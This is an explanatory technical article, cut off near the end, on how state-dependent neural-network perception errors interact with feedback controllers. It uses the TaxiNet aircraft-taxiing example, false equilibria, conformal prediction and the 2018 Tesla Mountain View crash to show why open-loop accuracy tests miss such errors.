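# How Controllers Keep Systems in States Where Perception Is Wrong

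## Perception error that depends on where the system is

In robotics, perception turns raw sensor data into the quantities a machine uses to steer. For instance, a car's perception system works out from a camera image how far the car is from the centre of its lane. Neural networks trained on labelled examples now do much of this work in cars, aircraft and drones. A controller, also called a policy, then turns the perceived quantities into actions such as a steering angle.

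When a machine acts on what it perceives, its actions move its camera, so the output of perception at one moment helps determine the input at the next. This closed loop makes it harder to say how accurate a perception system is. If a network labels archive photographs, an error on one photograph does not affect the next, but if it steers a vehicle, an error can take the vehicle to a place where the network is wrong again, or keep it there.

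### One cycle of the loop

The state of a vehicle is the set of physical quantities that fix its situation, such as position, heading and speed. Write $x_k$ for the state at step $k$. One cycle then runs as follows:

$$z_k = S(x_k, w), \qquad y_k = \mathrm{net}(z_k) = g(x_k) + e_k, \qquad u_k = h(y_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

The camera $S$ produces an image $z_k$, which depends on the state $x_k$ and on outside conditions $w$, such as the sun's angle or fog. The network computes the perceived quantities $y_k$ from the image. These should equal $g(x_k)$, the part of the state that the controller needs, but differ from it by an error $e_k$. The controller $h$ turns $y_k$ into an action $u_k$, and the physics $f$ turns the state and action into the next state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng,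 Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses the same chain, with different letters and no explicit $w$.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) includes conditions such as lighting in the same loop and compares the actual perception module with a perfect one that outputs $g(x_k)$ exactly. Engineers usually design the controller for the perfect module, but a proof that the car stays in its lane under perfect perception no longer applies once $e_k$ enters the loop.

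*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) combines the camera, network and controller into a single function from state to action. With the time of day and the weather fixed, the state determines the image, the image determines the network's output, and the output determines the action. A vehicle that returns to the same state under the same conditions therefore takes the same action, including any mistake in it.

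### TaxiNet, the running example

Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental program for taxiing an aircraft down a runway. Boeing developed it for a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes TaxiNet as having a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network that estimates two numbers from each image, and a hand-written controller that steers. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

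The two numbers are the cross-track error and the heading error. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines cross-track error as the horizontal distance between the runway centreline and the aircraft's long axis, and heading error as the angle between the two. Despite their names, both describe where the aircraft is, and the network can estimate either of them wrongly. If the cross-track error is 2 m and the network estimates 1 m, the perception error is −1 m.

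Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the equations. With $p$ for cross-track error in metres, $\theta$ for heading error in degrees, and hats for the network's estimates, the steering angle in degrees is

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

This is a proportional law: twice the perceived deviation gives twice the correction. The aircraft then moves according to

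$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

where the taxi speed $v$ is 5 m/s, $L$ is the 5 m between front and back wheels, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan on runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, and the flight simulator X-Plane supplies the images.

Suppose the aircraft is 2 m off the line and points straight down the runway. A perfect estimate gives a steering angle of −1.48°, and since $v/L$ is 1 per second, the aircraft turns back towards the line at about 1.48° per second. If the network outputs 1 m instead, the steering angle and the rate of turn both halve. The aircraft is then slightly further out at the next step than with a perfect estimate, and the next image is taken from that position. If the network outputs zero, the aircraft doesn't steer and keeps rolling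 parallel to the line, which is the simplest case of a false equilibrium.

For small angles and perfect perception, the equations describe a damped motion in which deviations shrink to about a third of their size every 4.5 seconds, while the aircraft travels about 23 m. A camera that takes several images a second will therefore photograph nearly the same view many times before the steering changes it much.

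Published versions of TaxiNet differ, and results from one do not always apply to another. Katz and colleagues shrink each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal feed their network colour images of 360 by 200. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network of about 100 layers and a controller that responds to the accumulated deviation and the rate of change as well as to the current deviation, so past perception errors also accumulate in its steering. The steering gains of −0.013 and −0.44 that Lin, Pinto and Bansal give in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) look different only because they express the same law with angles in radians.

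Researchers still use this example. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built on the network from Katz and colleagues, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses aircraft taxiing to test how faithfully a learned model can imitate the camera.

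### Systematic and random error

Now split the perception error into two parts:

$$e_k = b(x_k) + n_k$$

The systematic part $b(x)$ is the network's average error when the system is in state $x$. The random part $n_k$ is the rest of the error, which averages zero at every state and takes a new value at each step. Strictly, $b$ also depends on the conditions $w$, and the function $b(x, w)$ is called the perception error map. A poor-perception region is a set of states where $b$ is large.

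Typical sources of $b$ are ordinary. When an aircraft near the edge of the runway points away from the centre, its camera image shows only a sliver of runway and gives little information for measuring position. A low sun casts long shadows, and at some hours the aircraft's own shadow falls across the image. Geng and colleagues mention cameras whose images blur at high speed, and laser scanners whose beams reflect badly when the sensor is at certain angles to its surroundings. Each cause of error lasts as long as the vehicle stays in that pose, at that speed or under that light.

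The split matters because averaging repeated measurements reduces only the random part of the error. If the network is off by 0.5 m on average at some spot, with random scatter of 1 m, averaging 100 images from that spot cuts the scatter to 0.1 m but neither reduces nor reveals the 0.5 m error. Similarly, a filter that smooths the network's output over time removes the scatter $n$ but passes the average error $b$ on to the controller.

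*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) models a milder kind of state-dependent error, in which the spread of the observation noise grows as the state moves away from its normal range. The noise averages to zero at every state, so $b$ is zero everywhere and only the size of $n$ varies. A vehicle in a region with such noise gets jittery readings, but the errors do not push it consistently to one side.

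Other treatments make no split. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models the perceived world as the actual world plus an error term, and studies the statistics of missed objects and measurement noise. Lin and colleagues model the estimate as the true state plus an error within fixed limits, and assume the worst error at every moment. This assumption covers a persistent bias, since the worst case may well be the same error repeated. But the analysis is conservative because it uses one limit for all states, so it must allow for large errors even where the network is accurate.

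Whether an error belongs in $b$ or $n$ depends on what the state includes, as TaxiNet shows. Katz and colleagues describe the aircraft by cross-track and heading error alone. Changes in the view along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible, enter their model through two extra random inputs. Chakraborty and Bansal include the distance down the runway in the state. The error caused by a misleading mark at one spot is therefore random variation in the first model and systematic error in the second, although the network and the runway are the same. When the state omits a relevant quantity, the resulting error is treated as noise but will not average out.

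Lighting poses the same problem over a longer time. When Akinwande and colleagues collect training images, they hold the lighting and similar conditions fixed within each simulated run, which is how daylight behaves over a few minutes. When they verify the system, they let these conditions take any allowed value at every step. This is harmless in a worst-case proof, because constant light is one of the cases covered. It would be a serious mistake in a probability calculation, because choosing the light at random at every step would treat the persistent error from an afternoon of low sun as noise that averages out.

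### How the state links one error to the next

Even if the random part is entirely fresh at each step, the total errors need not be independent of each other. The state carries over from one step to the next, and $b$ is a function of the state. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, makes this exact. For errors $m$ steps apart,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_k, e_{k+m}) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(b(x_k), b(x_{k+m})\big) + \mathrm{Cov}\big(n_k, b(x_{k+m})\big)$$

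The terms that contain $n_{k+m}$ have dropped out, because fresh noise is independent of everything before it. If $n_k$ also has no influence on later states, the last term is zero and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_k, e_{k+m}) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(b(x_k), b(x_{k+m})\big)$$

All the correlation between errors then comes through the state.

Suppose a vehicle's offset from its line follows $x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + d_k$, where $d_k$ is a random push from wind or a rough surface. The controller removes 5% of the offset per step. Let the systematic error be proportional to the offset, $b(x) = cx$. The correlation between $b(x_k)$ and $b(x_{k+m})$ is then $0.95^m$ for any nonzero $c$. It halves in between 13 and 14 steps and is about 0.36 after 20. If $b$ and $n$ contribute equally to the variance of the error, the correlation of the total error after 20 steps is half as large, about 0.18.

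This makes accuracy estimates from a recording less precise. If the correlation from one step to the next is 0.95, the average of $b$ over a long recording has about 39 times the variance it would have if the states were independent. A thousand consecutive images therefore give an estimate about as precise as 26 independent images would.

The shorter covariance formula is exact when something other than the network steers, such as a human driver. In the closed loop, the action $u_k$ depends on $y_k$, which contains the random error $n_k$, so this error affects the next state and adds a term to the covariance. How much this term matters depends on what else moves the vehicle. Suppose the controller subtracts a fraction $a$ of the perceived offset at each step, with $c = 0.2$ and $a$ chosen to give the factor of 0.95. If random pushes and sensor noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the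 covariance of $b$ at neighbouring steps is about 0.39 and the extra term is about −0.008, a correction of 2%. Without any pushes, the extra term is the larger of the two, but the vehicle hardly moves and both terms are less than 1% of the error's variance. In either case, both terms shrink by 5% per step, so the extra term does not change the persistence.

Covariance misses the worst case, though, which is a constant error, because it measures only variation around an average. If a vehicle stays in a single state with $b = 2$ m, its systematic error is 2 m at every step, and the covariance of that error within the run is zero. The average product of two errors, $\mathrm{E}[e_k e_{k+m}]$, does reflect the constant error, since it equals 4 m² however far apart in time the two errors are. Coupling between state and perception can therefore appear as correlated errors or as a constant error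 that no correlation plot shows.

### Which states a test contains

An open-loop test runs the network on fixed or recorded inputs, so its outputs do not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive the controller and so determine later inputs. The state-visit distribution is the share of time the system spends in each state under a given policy.

The two kinds of test can give different results for the same network because they weight its error map differently. In an invented example, the network is off by 0.2 m in most states and by 3 m in one region where perception is poor. If 5% of the recorded test images come from that region, the average error is 0.34 m. If the vehicle spends 40% of its time there when it steers by the network, the average is 1.32 m. Closed-loop distribution shift is the difference between the states in the test data and the states that the running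 system visits.

The way researchers collect images determines which states the images show. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 aircraft states evenly, with cross-track errors up to 11 m and heading errors up to 30° on either side. A test on these images would give a view from the runway's edge the same weight as one from the centreline, where a well-steered aircraft spends most of its time. Akinwande and colleagues record simulated runs in which the controller acts on the true state. The vehicle moves realistically, but a perception test on the images would still be open-loop, because perception errors never affect the vehicle's path. Geng and colleagues collect runs in which the controller acts on the network's outputs. The even sample also includes views from far off course, but only runs like Geng and colleagues' show how often the network's errors take the vehicle there.

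### Conformal prediction and the order of the data

Many attempts to quantify perception error rely on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on past cases to bound the error on a new one. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses that the guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, even when the network is poor or the sample is small.

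To bound the error in a new case, a designer collects errors on calibration cases not used in training, sorts them, and chooses the probability with which the bound should hold. With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90%, the bound is the 90th smallest error. If that is 1.2 m, the error in a new case will be at most 1.2 m with a probability of at least 90%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that, with $K$ calibration errors and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the error of rank $(K+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up.

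The rule works because of how the errors rank when the new one is sorted with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 in 90 cases out of 100. A 90% bound needs at least 9 calibration errors and a 99% bound at least 99, because with fewer the required rank is beyond the end of the list.

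The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case is called exchangeability. It requires that the calibration and test cases, taken together, be equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but successive moments of a single run generally do not. If an aircraft spends 99 steps near the centreline and then drifts towards the edge, the order of its errors matters, and the 90th smallest of the first 99 errors is a poor guide to the errors that follow.

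One solution is to treat each run as a single case and use its largest error as the score. With 99 independent runs, the 90th smallest of these scores bounds the error throughout a new run with 90% probability. Geng and colleagues build on this idea by taking separate maxima for separate regions of the state space. The older workaround, which sets a separate bound for every time step, needs much more data. For the bounds to hold over all 100 steps of a run with 90% probability, each step needs a 99.9% bound, which requires at least 999 runs.

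The new run must still come from the same source as the calibration runs, with the same controller, range of starting points and conditions. The 90% is an average over runs, so about one run in ten may exceed the bound, and the guarantee would still hold if all of those runs started near the runway's edge under a low sun.

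## How a controller can settle where perception is wrong

A feedback controller steers until the perceived deviation from its target is zero. If perception is wrong at that point, the vehicle comes to rest in the wrong place and the controller stops correcting. This can happen without random noise, so the examples below include only systematic error.

### A constant bias

Suppose a vehicle's sideways offset from its line is $x$ and the network always outputs $x + b$. At each step the controller subtracts a fraction $K$, the gain, of the perceived offset:

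$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k - K(x_k + b)$$

The factor $a$ describes how the offset changes without steering. If $a = 1$, the vehicle keeps its current offset. If $a$ is below 1, it drifts back towards the line, as it would in a shallow rut. If $a$ is above 1, it drifts away, as it would on a road that slopes down on both sides of the line.

At rest, $x_{k+1}$ and $x_k$ are equal, and solving for their common value gives

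$$x^* = -\frac{Kb}{1 - a + K}$$

The vehicle approaches this point from any start as long as $a - K$ lies between −1 and 1.

For $a = 1$, the gain cancels and $x^* = -b$. If the network estimates the vehicle's position as 0.5 m too far to the right, the vehicle settles 0.5 m to the left of the line. The gain affects how quickly it gets there, but not where it settles. For $a = 0.9$, stronger steering increases the offset from half the bias at $K = 0.1$ to 90% of it at $K = 0.9$, because the vehicle's own tendency to return has less effect relative to the steering. For $a = 1.05$, stronger steering reduces the offset from twice the bias at $K = 0.1$ to about 1.1 times the bias at $K = 0.5$.

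In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) derives a shift of the same form for a different fault, slightly wrong parameters in a neural-network controller. The shift is $(I - \Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\tilde\theta$, where $\Phi$ corresponds to $a - K$ and $\Lambda\tilde\theta$ to $-Kb$. In both cases, a constant fault in a stable loop produces a constant displacement.

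Control textbooks describe a similar-looking offset with a different cause. A proportional controller needs some perceived error to produce a constant force. In *Physical AI* (2026), for example, a robot climbs a slope slightly below its set speed because only a speed deficit generates the extra drive. If $a = 1$ and a side wind pushes the earlier vehicle by 0.1 m per step, it settles 0.5 m off at $K = 0.2$ but only 0.2 m off at $K = 0.5$. The controller perceives this offset correctly, and a higher gain reduces it.

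The usual remedy for an offset caused by a load is integral action, which adds up the perceived error over time and steers harder until that error is zero. It does not correct a perception bias, because it brings the perceived error $x + b$ to zero and so leaves the vehicle at exactly $-b$ for every value of $a$. For $a = 0.9$, that is further from the line than proportional control alone would leave it.

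In TaxiNet, a bias in either the cross-track or the heading estimate displaces the aircraft. In the equations that Katz and colleagues published, the aircraft holds its position only when its heading error and its steering angle are both zero. With constant biases $b_p$ in metres and $b_\theta$ in degrees, this happens at

$$p^* = -b_p - \frac{0.44}{0.74}\,b_\theta$$

A heading bias of about 2.5° would therefore hold the aircraft 1.5 m from the centreline, pointing straight down the runway, even if the network measured cross-track error perfectly. That distance is the limit in Boeing's requirement.

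### False equilibria

A constant bias moves the one resting place. An error that varies with position can create additional ones. Let the network's output be some function $h(x)$ of the true offset, and take $a = 1$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - K\,h(x_k)$$

The vehicle rests at any point $x^*$ where $h(x^*) = 0$. Since $h(x) = x + b(x)$, this means $b(x^*) = -x^*$, so the systematic error cancels the true offset.

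Whether the vehicle stays there depends on the slope of $h$. Let $\delta_k$ be a small distance from the rest point. Near that point $h$ is roughly $h'(x^*)\,\delta$, which gives

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx \big(1 - K\,h'(x^*)\big)\,\delta_k$$

The distance shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which is the case when

$$0 < K\,h'(x^*) < 2$$

The lower limit requires the perceived offset to increase as the true offset increases, so that the controller pushes the vehicle back when it strays. The upper limit rules out corrections so large that each one overshoots by more than the last. A false equilibrium is a rest point away from the target that satisfies both limits.

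A network that mistakes another runway marking for the centreline may still measure the distance to that marking accurately. Its slope there is then 1, the same as the slope of correct perception at the centreline. Any gain $K$ that holds the vehicle on the centreline will therefore also hold it on the wrong marking, so tuning $K$ cannot stop the vehicle from settling on the wrong marking without also stopping it from settling on the centreline.

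If $h$ is continuous and has two stable rest points, it must cross zero downwards between them. That crossing is an unstable rest point, and the side of it on which a vehicle starts determines which stable point the vehicle moves towards. If the network outputs zero over a whole stretch, as it does for the aircraft that rolls parallel to its line, the slope there is zero and the vehicle stays where it is until something moves it.

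The lower limit also applies to TaxiNet, where steering changes the heading first and the position only later. If the heading estimate is correct and the time steps are short, a state where the aircraft faces straight ahead and the perceived cross-track error is zero is stable if the perceived error rises as the true error rises, and unstable if the perceived error falls instead.

### A vehicle that settles 6 m off its line

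In a constructed example with $K = 0.5$, perception is perfect up to 3 m from the line and then goes wrong:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \le 3 \\ 9 - 2x & 3 < x \le 5 \\ x - 6 & x > 5 \end{cases}$$

Between 3 m and 5 m the output falls from 3 to −1. Beyond 5 m the network outputs the distance to a point 6 m from the true line. The output is zero at 0, 4.5 and 6 m, with slopes of 1, −2 and 1 respectively. At each step, a small displacement halves near 0 m and 6 m and doubles near 4.5 m.

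A vehicle that starts at 4.4 m moves to 4.3, 4.1, 3.7 and 2.9 m, and from there halves its distance to the line at every step. A vehicle that starts 20 cm further out goes the other way:

| Step | True offset (m) | Perceived offset (m) | Perceived offset predicted from the step before (m) | Mismatch (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | −0.20 | – | – |
| 1 | 4.70 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 4.90 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
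| 3 | 5.30 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 5.65 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.83 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.91 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

Every start below 4.5 m ends at the centre, and every start above 4.5 m ends at 6 m, where the perceived offset is zero. Neither the network nor the controller here has any memory, so the error persists only because of the position. A filter that stores old estimates can preserve an error in other ways.

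This network would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose the test positions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 m, which is plausible if someone steers the vehicle well. About 97.7% of the images come from places where the error is zero, and the mean absolute error is about 3.8 cm. Only about one image in 2,300 comes from beyond 5 m, so a test with 1,000 images has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing none. But once the vehicle has settled, the error is 6 m on every image, about 160 times the test average.

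A closed-loop test can also miss the fault if the tester looks only at averages. With starts from the same distribution, about one run in 740 begins beyond 4.5 m and ends at the false equilibrium. All the others end at the centre, so the average final error is less than 1 cm. To find the fault, the tester would have to look at the worst runs or deliberately start some runs far from the line.

How long the vehicle stays at 6 m depends on what else pushes it. A single push of more than 1.5 m towards the line makes it leave, while a vehicle at the centre needs a push of more than 4.5 m to end up at 6 m. If random pushes have a standard deviation of 0.5 m per step, the vehicle would typically leave 6 m within a few hundred steps and practically never get there from the centre. These results depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and the vehicle would stay longer at a wrong line with a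 wider surrounding region.

### Why a check on perceived motion finds nothing

Many systems check their sensors by comparing the perceived motion with the motion that the controls should have caused. With $y_k = h(x_k)$ for the perceived offset and $u_k = -K y_k$ for the action, the check computes a residual, the mismatch in the table's last column:

$$r_{k+1} = y_{k+1} - (y_k + u_k)$$

Near 6 m, $y_k = x_k - 6$. The vehicle really does move by $u_k$, so

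$$y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} - 6 = x_k + u_k - 6 = y_k + u_k$$

and the residual is exactly zero. The perceived coordinate obeys the same equation as the true one, because subtracting a constant from a position does not change how it moves. In the table, the mismatch is nonzero for three steps, while the vehicle crosses the region where the error is still changing, and then disappears. A check that averages over a long period, or that starts after the vehicle has settled, would find nothing. If the random scatter in the network's output is around 1 m, even the three early mismatches would be hard to pick out.

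*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives a general theorem behind this for linear systems. No monitor can detect a falsified output if a normal run from another starting state would have produced the same output. The paper studies attackers who falsify measurements, but the condition also applies to accidental errors. A vehicle at rest 6 m off its line, with a measurement error of −6 m, produces the same output as a vehicle at rest on the line with no error. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) makes the same point about robot arms, for which a constant offset in an object's reported position is indistinguishable from a displaced object until the gripper makes contact.

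Deliberate test movements can expose a false equilibrium if they are large enough to leave the region where the perception error is constant. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, injecting a known signal does not make an undetectable falsification detectable. In the 6 m example, which is linear only beyond 5 m, a nudge of 0.5 m changes the true and the perceived offset by the same amount, so it does not reveal the error. A nudge of 1.5 m towards the line takes the vehicle to 4.5 m, where the network outputs 0 instead of the expected −1.5 m. However, a movement that large may not be safe on a runway.

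Once the controller has settled in the wrong place, an independent absolute measurement would reveal the fault. Such a measurement locates the vehicle relative to the runway or road and is unaffected by the camera's error. It could come from a satellite position combined with an accurate map, or from a radio beacon beside the runway. Wheel sensors and accelerometers measure only changes, so their readings are consistent with the faulty network's output unless someone supplies a trustworthy starting position. A second network trained on the same images gives an absolute position but may well detect the same wrong line.

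The results of Pasqualetti and colleagues also give the number of sensors required. With one sensor, an output of zero is always believable, because some position produces it. With two, simultaneous readings of 0 m and 6 m match no position, which reveals a fault but not which sensor is wrong. With three sensors and a single fault, the faulty sensor is the one that disagrees with the other two.

### Obstacles make small errors decisive

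The false equilibrium in the example requires an error of 6 m. Much smaller errors can matter near obstacles because of the geometry rather than the network.

Many robots navigate with a potential function, which resembles a landscape with its lowest point at the target and hills at the obstacles. The controller moves the robot downhill. If an obstacle stands directly between the robot and the target, the robot has to pass it on one side or the other. Under a smooth controller, two robots that start close enough together pass on the same side, unless a dividing line runs between their starting points. A robot that starts on that line goes to neither side and usually ends up at a saddle point, where the ground rises ahead and behind and falls away to the left and right.

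Redesigning the landscape cannot remove the problem. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, cite the known result that a continuous controller with fixed rules must have equilibria besides the target when there is an obstacle in the space. With perfect perception this hardly matters, because the starting points that lead to these equilibria form a line with no width, and any disturbance pushes the robot off it. But according to *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025), arbitrarily small measurement noise can give the set of such points a positive size, so the robot is no longer guaranteed to reach the target from almost every starting point.

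Murillo-González and Poveda (2022), in *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance*, apply this to a robot that locates itself with a camera and a neural network. They assume that the position error never exceeds some limit $\varepsilon$, and their proposition holds for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small. If the robot starts within $\varepsilon$ of the dividing line, with some clearance from the obstacle, then some sequence of perception errors within the limit keeps it near the line, committed to neither side, for a guaranteed time. That time is roughly how long the robot would take to cover its clearance from the obstacle at full speed. They also cite an earlier example in which chosen errors turn a saddle point into a stable resting place.

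Such small errors suffice because they can cancel the steering. Suppose the controller steers away from the dividing line at a speed proportional to the perceived distance from it. If the robot is 2 cm to the left and the network's error is 2 cm to the right, the perceived distance is zero and the robot continues straight towards the obstacle. The proposition establishes that a harmful sequence of errors exists, but not that a real network would produce it. Random noise that changed at each step would soon tip the robot to one side. A systematic error is more dangerous. For example, a network that rounded every offset below 2 cm to zero would remove the sideways steering everywhere within 2 cm of the line.

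Murillo-González and Poveda propose solving this by switching between two landscapes. Each covers only part of the space, leaves out a different side of the obstacle, and has the target as its only flat point, so neither contains a saddle. The controller stores which landscape is active and switches with hysteresis, meaning that the threshold for switching one way differs from the threshold for switching back.

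Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the heights of the two landscapes at the perceived position. In one of the simulations, the controller may leave landscape 1 once $V_1$ is at least 1.01 times $V_2$, and must leave it when $V_1$ exceeds 1.1 times $V_2$. It can return only when $V_2$ is at least 1.01 times $V_1$. A perception error can affect which side the robot takes, but it cannot keep reversing the decision unless it is large enough to cross the gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning. If the controller always used the lower landscape, a tiny error could reverse the choice at every step and leave the robot wavering in front of the obstacle.

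Their theorem states that for any tolerance and any bounded set of permitted starts, there exist training data and a perception map with which every run avoids the obstacle and ends within that tolerance of the target. It covers a single obstacle that is far enough from the target, and a robot that directly controls its velocity. It also assumes that there is enough training data to make the perception error as small as necessary everywhere the robot may go, and that the error changes by at most $L$ metres per metre travelled. The error at any point is then no larger than the error at a training point plus $L$ times the distance between the two points.

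That last assumption excludes the kind of fault in the 6 m example. There the error grows by 3 m per metre between 3 m and 5 m. A perfect result at 3 m therefore guarantees only that the error at 5 m is at most 6 m, and the actual error there is 6 m. Only data from further out would help. Switching between landscapes would not help, because both depend on the same perceived position and have their lowest point at the target. If the network places the robot at the target, both are flat at that point and the robot stops.

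In simulation, the method worked despite noisy positions, the loss of half the camera's images, and clouds that hid part of the view, even when the training images contained no clouds. Berkane and colleagues also use hysteresis, and their method handles any number of ellipsoidal obstacles. Their robot heads straight for the target until it comes near an obstacle, slides around it at a fixed distance, and then resumes its course. Their design assumes that the robot's position is known, and they claim only some robustness to disturbances.

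Adding random motion is another way to move a robot off a saddle point. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) combines a pull towards the target with noise whose strength grows with the square of the robot's distance from the target. It proves that the robot reaches the target with probability one, assuming that the controller knows the true distance. If the controller used a perceived distance instead, the noise would vanish at a false equilibrium, where the robot would need it to escape.

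### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), killing the driver. The car was steering itself with Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Tesla's Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives its findings in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The car had been travelling in the second lane from the left, next to a lane that exits to the left. A paved wedge called a gore separated the two lanes. It widened towards the barrier and had a painted line on each side, so it looked somewhat like a lane.

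*Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020) summarises the car's data log as the NTSB presented it. Autosteer began to steer left, towards the gore, 5.9 seconds before impact, about 170 m from the barrier. It tracked both lines of its lane until about 5 seconds before impact, then lost them and began to follow lines to the left. At 3.9 seconds, the cruise control no longer detected a car ahead, and the Tesla started to accelerate from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75. At 3.5 seconds, it was nearly centred in the gore and was tracking the painted lines on either side. The NTSB's preliminary report, cited in IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, had put the start of the steering movement at 7 seconds.

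The data support one link between motion and perception, which is that the car's movement to the left brought it between two lines that it then tracked as if they marked a lane. A Tesla engineer testified that the system follows lane lines if they are clearly marked, according to text from *The Washington Post* archived in the AI Incident Database. In the middle of the gore, a car that steers by such lines would perceive little offset to correct, much like the vehicle 6 m off its line.

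The evidence does not establish that the car had settled at a false equilibrium. The published findings do not include the lateral offset that Autosteer computed, and 3.5 seconds is too short to tell whether the car had settled or was passing through. The loss of the lane lines does not explain the first movement either, because by this timeline the steering began almost a second earlier. According to an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*, NTSB staff could not determine exactly why the car steered left, but thought the likely cause was a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine on the cameras and an unusually close car ahead. The NTSB's probable cause includes both "system limitations" in Autopilot and the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system.

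Some evidence suggests that the error recurred at this spot. The driver's family told investigators that the car had often steered towards the same gore. Wagman's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (2020) reports that the NTSB searched 15 days of logs, focusing on the driver's commute, and found one similar event. On 27 February, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 6° towards the gore, and a correction of 1.3° away from it followed two seconds later. The driver's hands were on the wheel that time. Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature* says the driver had corrected the car on earlier trips. That the logs showed only one such event besides the crash suggests that the location alone did not cause the error, and that light, traffic or the car's exact path also had to be unfavourable.

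Neither the forward collision warning nor automatic emergency braking activated before the crash, so no second system interrupted the steering. Tesla later improved the recognition of faded lane markings and added a warning for the end of the drivable space ahead. According to Wagman, that warning uses the cameras but not radar. It measures something other than lane position, but it is not independent in the sense the 6 m example requires, because glare on the cameras can affect both the warning and the lane position estimate.

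## How the policy decides which states perception must handle

A perception error in a given state does harm only if the vehicle reaches that state, and the policy determines how often that happens. The more the visited states differ from the tested ones, the further the error rate in use can therefore exceed the rate measured in testing.

### Two averages of the same errors

Let $\ell(x)$ be the probability that perception makes an error in state $x$, where an error means an output that is off by more than some tolerance. Write $q(x)$ for the share of test images from state $x$, and $d_\pi(x)$ for the state-visit distribution under policy $\pi$. The error rates in the test and in the loop are

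$$E_{\text{test}} = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x), \qquad E_{\text{loop}} = \sum_x d_\pi(x)\,\ell(x)$$

If no state's share of the visits is more than $C$ times its share of the test data, then

$$E_{\text{loop}} = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{d_\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x) \;\le\; C\,E_{\text{test}}, \qquad C = \max_x \frac{d_\pi(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose perception errs 90% of the time in one region and 1% of the time everywhere else. If the region makes up 1% of the test data, the measured error rate is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.9%. Under a policy that spends 40% of its time in the region, the error rate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 1%, or 36.6%.

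Here $C$ is 40, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 76%. The error rate actually rises about 19-fold. The bound is loose because it also multiplies the errors outside the region by 40, although the vehicle spends less time there than the test data suggest.

The gap between the two rates equals the covariance, over the test states, between the ratio $d_\pi/q$ and the error rate $\ell$. If perception were equally reliable everywhere, the gap would be zero however much the policy's visits differed from the test data. The gap can also be negative. If a policy never entered the region, perception's error rate would be 1%, about half the test result.

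If the test data contain no images from a state that the vehicle visits, $C$ is infinite and the test gives no upper bound on the error rate in the loop. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classes this as the hardest case. If the test data contain a few such images, a tester who knows the visit shares can reweight the results. In the example, about 10 of 1,000 test images would come from the region, and they would carry 40% of the weight after reweighting.

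### A change in perception changes the visits

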